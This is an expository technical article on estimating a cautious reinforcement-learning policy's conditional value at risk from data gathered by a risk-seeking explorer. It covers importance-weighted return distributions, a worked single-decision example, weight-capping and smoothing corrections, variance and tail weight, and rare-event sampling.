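# Estimating a Risk-Averse Policy's Tail Returns from a Risk-Seeking Explorer's Data

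## The problem: judging a cautious policy by a bold policy's record

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make decisions by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy gives the probability that it takes each action in each state. An episode is a run from a starting state to an end, and its return, written G, is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards given less weight. Both the policy's choices and the environment's responses can be random, so a policy has a distribution of returns. The cumulative distribution function (CDF) describes this distribution completely by giving, for each value t, the probability that the return is at most t.

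Off-policy evaluation uses data collected by one policy to estimate how another would perform. It is needed when a trial run of the new policy would be expensive or dangerous. The task is awkward when the policy that collected the data, the explorer (β), took risks to gather experience, while the policy to be deployed, the target policy (π), avoids them. Someone has to estimate how bad the target's worst episodes would be before deploying it, often using only the explorer's episodes.

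### Measuring the bad tail

An average return can hide rare disasters. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, give the example of a patient who needs a knee replacement. The patient will have the operation only once or twice, so has reason to care more about the spread of possible results than about the average over hundreds of operations.

The α-quantile of the returns is the smallest value t for which the probability of a return at or below t reaches α. With α = 0.05, it marks the border of the worst 5% of episodes but doesn't show how bad the returns beyond that border are. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α measures this by averaging the returns over the worst fraction α of episodes. Higher returns are better, so a lower CVaR means worse returns in those episodes. CVaR equals the mean at α = 1 and approaches the worst possible return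 as α shrinks towards 0 (Gagne and Dayan, 2021, *Two steps to risk sensitivity*).

The definition in words needs care when many episodes have exactly the same return, because the border of the worst 5% can then fall inside a block of identical outcomes. The following formula works in every case:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_b \left\{\, b - \frac{E[(b-G)_+]}{\alpha} \right\}$$

Here b is a candidate threshold, E is the average over episodes, and $(b-G)_+$ is how far the return G falls below b, or zero if it doesn't. The maximum occurs when b is the α-quantile. The fraction is then how far the worst episodes fall below that quantile on average, so subtracting it from b gives their average return.

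### Whole episodes or single steps

When an episode contains several decisions, one can take the worst 5% once, over complete episodes, or take it afresh at every step. The static version is the CVaR of the whole return G. The nested version, which some authors call dynamic, works backwards from the last step. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) writes it as

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha\big[R_0 + \gamma\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha[R_1 + \gamma\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha[R_2 + \dots]]\big]$$

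where $R_t$ is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor.

The two can give very different values for the same policy. In an example from Gagne and Dayan, the agent's first move leads to a return of 2 with probability 0.9 and to a second decision with probability 0.1. At the second decision it can take a certain 0, or gamble on a return of 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. Over complete episodes, the plan to gamble returns −2 with probability 0.01, 1 with probability 0.09 and 2 otherwise, so at α = 0.1 its worst tenth averages 0.7, compared with 0 for the plan to take the certain 0. The nested calculation reverses the order. The worst tenth of the gamble is −2, so the second decision is valued at −2. The worst tenth of outcomes from the first move consists of reaching that decision, so the whole plan also scores −2, while the plan to take the certain 0 still scores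 0.

The gap grows with longer chains. Gagne and Dayan extend the example with a few more chance events, so that from the second decision there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a return of −5. This outcome hardly changes the static CVaR, but the nested calculation carries the full −5 back through every stage, and an agent that maximises nested CVaR accepts a certain −4 at the outset to avoid it. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes nested CVaR as the expected value under the assumption that the worst fraction α of transitions occurs at every time step.

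The advantage of the nested version is time consistency. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) defines a policy as time consistent if, at every stage, the rest of the policy is still optimal given the history so far. Static CVaR lacks this property. In the example, an agent that recomputes its CVaR at the second decision will drop the gamble it had planned, because −2 is worse than 0. The best policy for static CVaR may also have to depend on the rewards so far. Keramati and colleagues avoid this complication by searching only among policies that do not depend on past rewards.

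Many algorithms recompute CVaR at each state, applying the same α to the remaining return. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, argue that this may not maximise either static or nested CVaR, and that it can be too optimistic as well as too cautious. So even if a developer says that a policy "optimises CVaR", someone still has to estimate its static CVaR.

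These difficulties matter much less to an evaluator than to someone choosing a policy. An evaluator takes the policy as fixed and wants to know how its worst episodes end. Static CVaR also depends only on the distribution of complete returns, while nested CVaR depends on when the random outcomes are determined as well. If a single draw had settled the three outcomes in the example, with the same probabilities, nested CVaR would also have been 0.7. From here on, CVaR means the static version, and the quantity to estimate is the average return over the worst fraction α of complete episodes.

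### Why the explorer and the target differ

Researchers may collect data with a policy that nobody intends to deploy because cautious policies explore poorly. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a small maze with two routes to the goal. The short route usually has a low cost but carries a small probability of a very large one, while the long route has a fixed, acceptable cost. A risk-averse agent ought to learn the long route. When the very large cost was rare enough, an existing risk-averse algorithm learned neither route and never reached the goal. McCarthy and colleagues attribute the failure to too little exploration, which they trace to the algorithm's overestimate of the long route's cost. This is their interpretation of one toy maze, but *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), whose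 method applies pessimism during data collection, also reports an inherent trade-off between pessimism and exploration.

Explorers are bold in different ways, and the differences affect what ends up in the record.

Some explorers favour high-variance outcomes. Mavrin, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, show how this can happen by accident. Their simplest explorer adds a bonus to each action's estimated mean, proportional to the spread of its estimated returns. Part of that spread reflects ignorance and disappears with experience, but the rest is randomness in the returns and remains. In a test with ten actions, the best had a standard deviation of 1 and the other nine a standard deviation of 5, and the bonus kept steering the explorer to the noisy ones. Mavrin and colleagues fixed this by letting the bonus decay over time. Other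 agents are designed to seek risk. One in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) maximises the average of its best episodes, whereas CVaR averages the worst, in a grid where more risk brings a higher best case and a lower mean. Oh, Kim and Yun (2022), in *Risk Perspective Exploration in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, vary the risk level on a schedule during training, which *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) describes as running from risk-seeking to risk-averse. The data from such a run therefore come from a series of policies with different risk preferences.

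Other explorers are optimistic about actions they have rarely tried. Keramati and colleagues built one with a cautious goal, which is to find a policy with a good CVaR quickly. For each action in each state, it lowers the estimated CDF of returns by an amount proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times it has tried that action there. This moves probability from the worst returns to the highest possible one, so a rarely tried action looks attractive until the data show otherwise. Once an action's bad tail is well established, this explorer has no reason to try that action again, whereas a variance-seeking explorer might keep trying it indefinitely. In simulations of machine replacement, diabetes and HIV treatment, the method found good CVaR policies substantially faster than simpler exploration did. Keramati and colleagues recommend it where bad outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic.

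A third group receives extra reward for novelty. *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues, 2022) describes the two usual forms. A count-based bonus is 1/√N for entering a state that the agent has visited N times. A prediction-based bonus is proportional to the error of a model that predicts, for example, the next state. Where the environment is truly random, this error never goes away, so the explorer can linger there much as a variance-seeking one would.

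### Two policies from one store of data

A single policy that both explores and performs has to compromise. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared optimistic and pessimistic policies on two simulated robots, each with two qualities of starting data. In all four settings, the pessimistic policy did better when the task stayed the same, and the optimistic one did better when the task changed. Several groups have avoided the compromise by training two policies on the same recorded experience.

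The DEEP algorithm (Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues, 2021, *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*) trains a task policy on the real reward and an exploration policy on a novelty bonus alone. An acting policy that combines the two collects the data. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to the product of the probabilities the two policies give that action. In practice, it draws a handful of actions from the task policy and picks one, giving more weight to the novel ones, so it is unlikely to do anything the task policy would almost never do. At test time, the task policy runs alone.

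Schäfer and colleagues separate the two more completely. Their explorer chooses every action and learns from the task reward plus a novelty bonus, while the other policy learns from the explorer's data using only the task reward. The second policy reached its final performance with up to about 40% fewer interactions than conventional novelty-driven training needed, but its results were unstable in several tasks. They suspected that the two policies had drifted too far apart, and penalties that kept them closer reduced the instability. Large differences between the policies are also a problem for an evaluator who has only the explorer's data.

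Two designs from 2023 collect data with an optimistic policy and train a pessimistic one on it. OPARL, introduced by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Decoupling Exploration and Utilization*, uses several value estimates for each action. Its optimistic policy collects data guided by the highest estimate, and its pessimistic policy learns from the same data guided by the lowest. In *Offline Pretraining for Online RL*, Sobol Mark, Sharma and colleagues (2023) let an optimistic explorer use the whole interaction budget, then train a separate pessimistic policy from scratch on all the recorded data. This step, which they call offline retraining, produces the policy that is evaluated and deployed. In their illustrative grid, the explorer reached the goal by a better route than the original demonstrations had taken, but never by the optimal one. A policy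 that learned the optimal route from this data would run episodes that do not appear in full anywhere in the data.

Pessimism in these designs means assuming the worst about what the data leave unknown, whereas risk aversion means disliking bad outcomes even when their odds are known. McCarthy and colleagues' design comes closer to a risk-averse target. Its target policy must keep the CVaR of its costs under a limit, while a separate exploring policy, which only samples actions during training, uses optimistic estimates of both reward and cost.

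All five groups worked in simulators, where they could test the finished policy as often as they liked. When people don't have a simulator they trust to model rare failures, the explorer's data may be all they have for evaluating the policy.

### A single decision

A small example shows the difficulty. Each episode is one choice between a cautious action and a bold one. Either action can fail, and a failure returns −10.

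| | Cautious action | Bold action |
|---|---|---|
| Return if it succeeds | 1 | 2 |
| Probability of failure (return −10) | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| How often the target takes it | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| How often the explorer takes it | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The target fails with probability 0.95 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00475 + 0.005 = 0.00975, or just under 1%. Slightly more than half of those failures come from the bold action, although the target takes it in only one episode in twenty.

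For the target's CVaR at α = 0.05, fill up the worst 5% of episodes from the bottom. Failures supply 0.00975 of it. The remaining 0.04025 consists of the next-worst outcome, a return of 1, which is plentiful. The average is

(0.00975 × (−10) + 0.04025 × 1) / 0.05 = −1.145.

The maximum formula gives the same value. The 0.05-quantile is 1, and a failure returns 11 less, so the result is 1 − (0.00975 × 11)/0.05 = 1 − 2.145 = −1.145. The looser definitions give wrong values here. Averaging only the returns strictly below the quantile gives −10, and averaging all returns at or below it gives about 0.89.

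The explorer fails with probability 0.2 × 0.005 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.081. That is more than 5%, so its worst 5% of episodes are all failures and its CVaR is −10. The two policies' mean returns are much closer than their CVaRs, at about 0.94 for the target and 0.83 for the explorer.

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 of the explorer's episodes and none of the target's. About 81 of them are failures, 80 after the bold action and one after the cautious action. The worst 50 returns are therefore all −10, and so is their average. The evaluator would get the same average for any target, because the calculation doesn't use the target's action probabilities. But the true CVaR is −0.1 for a target that always takes the cautious action and −10 for one that always takes the bold action. To account for the target's probabilities, the evaluator has to weight each episode by the probability of its action under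 the target divided by the probability of that action under the explorer.

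## Reweighting the explorer's returns

In the running example, a record of the cautious action gets the weight 0.95/0.2 = 4.75, so it counts as almost five of the target's episodes. A record of the bold action gets 0.05/0.8 = 0.0625, so sixteen such records count as one episode. Statisticians call this technique importance sampling.

The usual way to apply the weights is to multiply each return by its weight and average the products. With the expected mix of 1,000 records, this gives 0.938, the target's true mean return. However, *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) points out that weighted returns correct only the mean, so the average of the worst 5% of the products isn't the CVaR. The products aren't returns that any episode could have. The one cautious failure becomes −47.5, and each bold failure becomes −0.625. The worst 50 products average −1.56, whereas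 the target's CVaR is −1.145. For a target that always takes the bold action, the same calculation gives −12.5, although no episode can return less than −10.

Multiplying changes the values of the returns. An evaluator of the tail needs to keep the values and change how often each one counts.

### Weighting the count

The CDF of returns is a count of this kind, since F(t) adds up the target's probabilities for all the episodes that return t or less. Write h for a possible episode, g(h) for its return, and 1{…} for an indicator that equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. Then

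$$F(t) = \sum_h P_\pi(h)\,1\{g(h) \le t\} = \sum_h P_\beta(h)\,\frac{P_\pi(h)}{P_\beta(h)}\,1\{g(h) \le t\}$$

The second step multiplies and divides by the episode's probability under the explorer. An episode's probability under a policy is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's probabilities for starting states, transitions and rewards. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio of the two episode probabilities. This leaves the product of π(a|s)/β(a|s) over the episode's steps, which is the episode's importance weight w.

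The right-hand side is now the average of w · 1{G ≤ t} over the explorer's episodes, and an evaluator with n such episodes can estimate it directly:

$$\hat F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,1\{G_i \le t\}$$

Each term has expectation F(t), so the estimate is unbiased at every t. Chandak and colleagues also prove that its largest error over all t goes to zero as the number of episodes grows.

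The derivation needs no model of the environment and holds even when the policies observe only part of the state. It requires the explorer's probability for each recorded action, and the explorer must give nonzero probability to every action the target might take. The episodes can come from several explorers, provided each episode's weight uses the probabilities of the policy that produced it. This helps when the explorer's risk preference changed during training, as in the schedules of Oh and colleagues. An explorer that learns from its earlier episodes violates the convergence proof's assumption that episodes are independent, but the estimate stays unbiased because each term still has the correct expectation given the earlier episodes.

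Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021) independently arrived at the same estimator in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, for problems where each episode is a single decision made after observing a context. One passage of their paper gives the weight as β/π instead of the π/β their estimator uses. The error is easy to detect in the running example, where the inverted ratio would give each bold record a weight of 16 and put the probability of failure at 1.28, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1.

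### Reading CVaR off the CDF

With the correct weights, the expected 1,000 records give the following estimate.

| Outcome | Records | Weight of each | Contribution to F̂ | F̂ at this return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 after the bold action | 80 | 0.0625 | 0.00500 | |
| −10 after the cautious action | 1 | 4.75 | 0.00475 | 0.00975 |
| 1 | 199 | 4.75 | 0.94525 | 0.95500 |
| 2 | 720 | 0.0625 | 0.04500 | 1.00000 |

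The explorer failed in 81 of its 1,000 episodes. Reweighting these episodes gives an estimate of 0.00975, which matches the target's true failure probability. Almost half of the estimate comes from the single cautious failure.

To get CVaR, the evaluator sorts the records by return and adds up their weights, divided by n, from the bottom until the total reaches α. The return at that point is the estimated quantile, b̂. Here the total is 0.00975 after the failures and passes 0.05 among the returns of 1, so b̂ = 1. The evaluator then uses b̂ as the threshold in the CVaR formula and replaces the average over episodes with a weighted one:

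$$\widehat{\text{CVaR}}_\alpha = \hat b - \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(\hat b - G_i)_+$$

The threshold and failure probability both match the target's true values, so the estimate equals the true CVaR of −1.145. If the weights are so small that their total never reaches α, Chandak and colleagues use the largest recorded return as b̂. *SCOPE-RL* (2023) describes a Python library for off-policy evaluation that includes this method of estimating the CDF and the risk measures that depend on it.

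Anyone programming the estimate from Chandak and colleagues' paper should use the formula in the appendix. The simpler formula in the main text adds up all the weighted returns at or below the quantile and divides by α, which is correct only when returns are continuous. In the running example, it would include every return of 1 and give a CVaR of 16.955, far above the best possible return. The appendix does contain a misprint. It defines CVaR as the smallest value of the expression over all thresholds, which is not finite for the lower tail. The correct definition uses the largest value, as *Distributional Offline Policy Evaluation with Predictive Error Guarantees* (2023) does. The estimator printed below the definition is correct.

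### Why the CVaR estimate is biased

An unbiased estimate of the CDF gives an unbiased estimate of the mean, because the mean is a linear function of the CDF. CVaR isn't linear, because it involves a maximum over thresholds. The expression being maximized can be estimated without bias at any threshold fixed in advance. But the evaluator chooses the threshold that maximizes the estimate on the same data, and the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages. So, provided the weights sum to at least α, the plug-in estimate of CVaR is too high on average, and the target policy looks safer than it is.

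With a single record, the estimated CVaR in the running example is that record's return. Averaged over many repetitions, it would be the explorer's mean return, 0.83, instead of −1.145. With 1,000 records, the bias practically disappears. The estimated quantile is then almost always 1, and when it is 1, the estimate is a linear function of the estimated failure probability.

Larger samples remove the bias in the general case too. Huang and colleagues show that the error in CVaR is at most D/α times the largest error in the CDF, where D is the range of possible returns, so the CVaR estimate converges as the estimated CDF does. But D/α is large when α is small. With returns between −10 and 2 and α = 0.05, it is 240, so an error of 0.001 in the CDF can shift the CVaR estimate by up to 0.24.

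### Keeping the weights under control

A few large weights can dominate the sum and make the estimate vary widely from one dataset to the next. The weights also average 1 only in expectation. If the explorer happened to take the cautious action 220 times in 1,000 episodes instead of 200, F̂ would reach 1.09 at the largest return, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. Researchers have proposed several corrections, mostly for estimating mean returns, that affect the tail in different ways.

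The mildest fix leaves the weights alone and clips the CDF, replacing any value above 1 with 1. Huang and colleagues use this fix in their analysis. Clipping doesn't change CVaR at a small α, because the calculation uses only the part of the CDF below the α-quantile.

Normalising divides by the sum of the weights instead of n, so the estimated CDF always ends at 1, but it also biases the estimate towards the explorer. With only one record, the weight cancels out and the estimate is on average the explorer's CDF, as Chandak and colleagues show. The bias shrinks as records accumulate. At 1,000 records in the running example, it is about 0.00002 by a standard approximation, on a failure probability of 0.00975. The bias is upwards here because the explorer fails more often than the target. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the normalised CDF was at least as accurate as the plain one.

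Another common repair caps the weights themselves, replacing w by the smaller of w and a limit M. In the running example, a cap of 2 leaves the bold records alone and cuts the weight of each cautious record from 4.75 to 2. The estimated failure probability becomes

(80 × 0.0625 + 1 × 2)/1,000 = 0.007,

and the estimated CVaR rises from −1.145 to −0.54. The target appears to be much safer than it is.

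This happens in every dataset where the cap reduces the weight of an episode below the quantile. Lowering a weight can only lower F̂(t), which means less probability on bad returns. It also shrinks the amount that the CVaR formula subtracts from the threshold, so the estimate can only go up. The cap lowers the weights of episodes with actions that the target takes much more often than the explorer does. In the example, it removes more than half of the probability of failing after the cautious action, which the target normally takes, and none of the probability of failing after the bold one.

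Capping often gives a conservative estimate of the mean return, so developers can easily miss that it doesn't reliably do the same for CVaR. With the cap of 2, the estimated mean in the example falls from 0.94 to 0.42, because most of the weight removed belonged to successes.

Normalising after capping doesn't reliably solve the problem. The capped weights in the example add up to 450 instead of 1,000, and dividing by 450 gives an estimated failure probability of 0.0156, which is too high. If the bold action never failed, the true failure probability would be 0.00475 and the same procedure would give 0.0044, which is too low. The direction of the error depends on whether capping removes a larger or smaller share of weight from the failures than from the other records. The evaluator could instead assign all the missing probability to the worst return, which is safe but here gives a CVaR of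 −10, the worst value possible.

### Smoother corrections

Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2025), in *Minimax off-policy evaluation and learning with subgaussian and differentiable importance weighting*, replace each weight by a power mean of the weight and 1:

$$w_{\lambda,s} = \big((1-\lambda)\,w^s + \lambda\big)^{1/s}$$

The parameter λ runs from 0, which leaves each weight unchanged, to 1, which sets every weight to 1. Metelli and colleagues concentrate on values of s at or below −1. With s = −1 the formula becomes w/(1 − λ + λw), which never exceeds 1/λ. They prove that, with a suitable λ, very large errors are much less likely than with plain or normalised weights.

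The power mean pulls large weights down and small ones up. The average corrected weight is at most 1 for these values of s, so the total probability can still fall short of 1, but the estimated failure probability can rise or fall. In the running example, with 1,000 records and a 5% error rate, Metelli and colleagues' formula gives a λ of about 0.036 and an estimated failure probability of 0.0094, which is slightly too low. With λ = 0.5 the estimate is 0.0111, because the many bold failures gain more weight in total than the cautious one loses. With λ = 1 it is the explorer's failure rate, 0.081.

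Their recommended λ shrinks as records accumulate, so the correction fades. At λ = 0.036 the loss in this example is only 0.0004, but their general bound on the bias is 0.16, many times the failure probability. The bound is designed for averages of quantities that are not close to zero, and it is of little use for the probability of a rare failure.

Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, change the way of averaging. For weighted rewards $z_1, \dots, z_n$ and a negative parameter λ, they compute

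$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\lambda z_i}\Big)$$

A very large z contributes almost nothing to the sum, so a single extreme record can't dominate the estimate. The estimate approaches the plain average as λ goes to 0 and lies below it for any negative λ. Behnamnia and colleagues tested the method on a heavy-tailed distribution with mean 1, using λ = −0.1 and 1,000 samples, and found that it cut the variance from 1.02 to 0.03. It also underestimated the mean by 0.16, and the shortfall was the same at 10,000 samples with the same λ.

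When rewards are positive, an estimate that is too low is cautious. But if the same formula is used for the CDF, with $z_i = w_i 1\{G_i \le t\}$, it estimates the probability of a bad return, and an estimate that is too low is dangerous. With λ = −0.1, the running example gives a failure probability of 0.0088.

The following table compares the corrections on the expected 1,000 records. The records' weights average exactly 1, so normalising or clipping the CDF changes nothing.

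| Correction | Failure probability | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| None, normalised weights, or CDF clipped at 1 | 0.0098 | −1.15 |
| Weights capped at 2 | 0.0070 | −0.54 |
| Weights capped at 2, then normalised | 0.0156 | −2.42 |
| Power mean, s = −1, λ = 0.036 | 0.0094 | −1.06 |
| Power mean, s = −1, λ = 0.5 | 0.0111 | −1.43 |
| Log-sum-exponential, λ = −0.1 | 0.0088 | −0.93 |

Behnamnia and colleagues list other published corrections. Like capping, any correction that never raises a weight can only make CVaR look better. One example is optimistic shrinkage, which replaces w with τw/(w² + τ) for some positive τ. A correction that also raises weights below 1, such as replacing w with w^a for some a between 0 and 1, can err in either direction.

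### When nobody recorded the action probabilities

This reweighting relies on knowing that the explorer took the cautious action with probability 0.2. Sometimes the log contains only the actions, not their probabilities, for instance when people made the decisions. This can also happen with software such as the DEEP algorithm, whose way of picking among candidate actions doesn't by itself produce the overall probability of the chosen one.

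The evaluator can instead estimate the explorer's policy from its records and put the estimate in the denominator of the weight. This can work better than using the true probabilities. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2019) studied the method for mean returns in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*. The estimate of the mean return is biased, but it converges to the true mean if the family of policies the evaluator fits includes the explorer's policy. In large samples, its variance is no higher than with the true probabilities.

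The gain comes from correcting for chance variation in the explorer's choices. Suppose again that the explorer took the cautious action 220 times in 1,000 episodes. Weighting by the true probabilities gives the cautious records a total weight of 1,045, when it should be 950. Using the observed frequency of 0.22 instead gives each record a weight of 0.95/0.22 ≈ 4.32, for a total of exactly 950.

Using estimated probabilities helps the tail much less than the mean. Hanna and colleagues note that the method can't correct for chance in the environment's responses, and the number of cautious failures in the record depends mostly on that chance. In the running example, estimated probabilities reduce the large-sample variance of the mean return by about 53%, but reduce that of the failure probability by only 0.2%. Huang and colleagues left open whether the advantage carries over to CDFs and risk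 measures. Chandak and colleagues argue that Hanna and colleagues' findings apply directly when the log contains the full state, because F̂(t) at a fixed t is an average. The example agrees with that argument, though the benefit is tiny.

An estimated policy can also use past states and actions, even if the explorer ignored them. Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*, proved that using a longer history steadily lowers the variance in large samples but increases the bias in small ones. If a log contains few relevant failures, the sample is effectively small even when the log is long, so a model that uses less history may be safer.

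Overfitting is a particular danger when estimating the tail. A very flexible model tends to give the recorded actions too much probability, which makes their weights too small, much as a cap would. In the extreme case where the model gives every recorded action a probability of 1, the weights in the example are 0.95 and 0.05, and the estimated failure probability is 0.00495, about half the true value. Hanna and colleagues suggest using separate validation data to choose the model.

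A worse problem arises when the explorer sees something that the log leaves out. For example, a warning light might come on before dangerous episodes, and the explorer might usually avoid the bold action when it does. If the log doesn't show the light, the bold action will appear safer than it would be for a target that can't see it. More data won't correct this, because the observed frequencies mix two situations in which the explorer behaved differently. Recorded probabilities would, because the few bold actions taken while the light was on would have a low recorded probability and so a high weight. Developers who control the explorer should therefore save the probability of each action when the explorer takes it.

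### Tests of the estimated CVaR

Chandak and colleagues tested the method in three simulated settings, repeating each experiment 30 times. The first was a type 1 diabetes simulator in which each episode is a day and the policy sets two parameters of an insulin-dosing rule. The second was a recommender system in which the reward is the user's interest in the chosen item. The third was a gridworld in which an agent moves around a plane without observing the full state, and two explorers supplied the data. Chandak and colleagues estimated the CDFs from about 95,000 episodes. They report that the method estimated the CDF and CVaR accurately in all three settings, but they show the CVaR results only as curves, without numerical errors. Confidence bounds on CVaR needed more data to tighten than those on the median.

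Huang and colleagues tested CVaR at α = 0.5 on a decision problem they built from the OptDigits classification dataset. Over 500 runs, the plain and normalised estimates both converged quickly to the true value as the sample grew.

Both groups used explorers whose data were much easier to reweight than a risk-seeking explorer's would be. In the recommender system, Chandak and colleagues' explorer was an even mixture of the target policy and random choice. In the gridworld, the target's share was a half for one explorer and three-quarters for the other. If an explorer follows the target half the time, no single decision can have a weight above 2. Huang and colleagues' explorer followed the target only a tenth of the time and otherwise chose at random, which allows weights of up to 10, but they estimated CVaR at α = 0.5, which averages the worse half of all outcomes. These results support the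 method when the explorer resembles the target or the tail is broad, but they don't test its accuracy for failures as rare as 1 in 100 in a risk-seeking explorer's data.

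## When bold data help and when they hurt

In the running example, the one cautious failure has a weight of 4.75 and each of the 80 bold failures has a weight of 0.0625. A second cautious failure among the explorer's 1,000 episodes would have raised the estimated failure probability from 0.00975 to 0.0145 and lowered the estimated CVaR from −1.145 to −2.19. One more bold failure would have lowered the estimated CVaR by only 0.014. So the data give a precise estimate of how often the bold action fails and a very poor one for the cautious action. How useful they are to the evaluator depends on which action causes the target's failures.

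### The tail weight

For n independent episodes, the variance of F̂(t) is the variance of a single term, w · 1{G ≤ t}, divided by n. Squaring the term gives

$$n\,\text{Var}[\hat F(t)] = E_\beta\big[w^2\,1\{G \le t\}\big] - F(t)^2$$

Multiplying by w inside an average over the explorer's episodes turns it into an average over the target's. One of the two factors of w can do this job, which leaves the other:

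$$n\,\text{Var}[\hat F(t)] = E_\pi\big[w\,1\{G \le t\}\big] - F(t)^2 = F(t)\,\big(W - F(t)\big)$$

Here W, the tail weight, is the average weight over the target's episodes that return t or less. In direct testing, where the evaluator runs the target and counts such episodes, every weight is 1 and the variance is F(t)(1 − F(t)). The explorer's data therefore give a lower variance than the same number of the target's own episodes when W is below 1, and a higher variance when W is above 1.

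The average weight over all the target's episodes is always at least 1, and in the running example it is 4.5. The tail weight can be much lower, but only if the explorer produces most of the target's bad episodes more often than the target does.

The variance of CVaR has the same form, with the shortfall (q − G)₊ in place of the indicator, where q is the α-quantile:

$$n\,\text{Var}\big[\widehat{\text{CVaR}}_\alpha\big] \approx \frac{1}{\alpha^2}\Big(E_\pi\big[w\,(q-G)_+^2\big] - E_\pi\big[(q-G)_+\big]^2\Big)$$

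The approximation treats the threshold as known. This matters little in large samples, because the CVaR formula takes a maximum over thresholds, and a small error in the threshold near that maximum barely changes the value. *Combining Retrospective Approximation with Importance Sampling for Optimising Conditional Value at Risk* (2022) bounds the variance of simulated tail losses with the same quantity, the squared excess times the weight. Because the excess is squared, a large weight on a catastrophic loss adds more to this quantity than the same weight on a mild one.

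Every failure in the running example falls 11 below the quantile, so the tail weight is the same for CVaR as for the failure probability. About 49% of the target's failures follow the cautious action and 51% the bold one, which gives

W = 0.487 × 4.75 + 0.513 × 0.0625 = 2.35.

The variance per episode is 0.0228, which is 2.4 times the 0.0097 for direct testing. The standard error of CVaR from 1,000 records is (11/0.05) × √(0.0228/1,000) = 1.05. The true value is −1.145, so an estimate one standard error too high would be about −0.1, and one equally too low would be about −2.2. Direct testing with 1,000 episodes would have a standard error of 0.68. The explorer's record therefore has an effective sample size of 424 episodes for this purpose.

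Now suppose the cautious action never failed. All the target's failures would follow the bold action, so the tail weight would be 0.0625. The target would fail in 0.5% of episodes and its CVaR would be −0.1. With 1,000 of the explorer's records, the standard error would be 0.12, compared with 0.49 for direct testing. The variance would be about 17 times lower because the evaluator would see 80 relevant failures instead of five. Normalising the weights would reduce the factor to about 12.

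A common rule of thumb for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives 221 in both cases because it uses only the weights and ignores which episodes failed. Computing Σw²/Σw over only the failed episodes gives an estimate of the tail weight. But the evaluator can't fully trust this estimate, since more than a third of such records would contain no cautious failure and would look just like the favourable case.

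With two actions, the tail weight equals 1, the break-even point, when the share of the target's failures that follow the cautious action equals the share of episodes in which the explorer takes that action. The explorer takes it in 20% of episodes, so the explorer's data would beat direct testing only if less than 20% of the target's failures followed the cautious action. The cautious action would then have to fail less than about once in 760 attempts, instead of once in 200.

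The formula also implies that the variance is lowest when the explorer takes each action with a probability proportional to π(a)√p(a), where p(a) is the action's probability of failure. In the example, the explorer would take the bold action 19% of the time, and the variance would be 30% lower than with direct testing. Any share between 5% and 51% would give a lower variance than direct testing, but the actual explorer's share is 80%, which is far too high.

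### Sampling failures on purpose

Specialists in rare-event simulation have long used importance sampling to produce bad outcomes deliberately, because plain simulation takes too many runs. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* that estimating a failure probability μ by plain simulation, with a relative error of ε, takes about (1 − μ)/(με²) runs. A relative error of 10% would take about 10,000 episodes for the target in the running example, and 100 billion for a failure probability of one in a billion. Similarly, Deo and Murthy (2023) note in *Importance Sampling for Minimization of Tail Risks* that the number of samples needed for CVaR grows in proportion to 1/α. They cite a study of portfolios of 100 stocks in which estimating the CVaR of the best portfolio to within 10% took about 14 years of observations, even at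 α = 1/40.

The ideal sampler produces only failures, each in proportion to its probability under the target. Every failure then has the same weight, μ, so the tail weight equals F and the variance formula gives zero. Building this sampler exactly requires the failure probability that the evaluator is trying to estimate, so practical methods only approximate the sampler.

Corso and colleagues train a policy to do so. In each round, their algorithm simulates episodes, ranks them by severity, and counts at least a fixed fraction of them as failures, starting with the worst, even if none is a real failure yet. It then weights those episodes by their probability in the original system and adjusts the policy to make them more likely. As the episodes get worse, the threshold for counting one as a failure moves towards real failure. The trained policy can either replace the one under test or control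 its surroundings, such as the movements of a pedestrian and the sensor noise that an autonomous car experiences. On a simulated inverted pendulum, the method was more accurate than plain simulation and used fewer samples.

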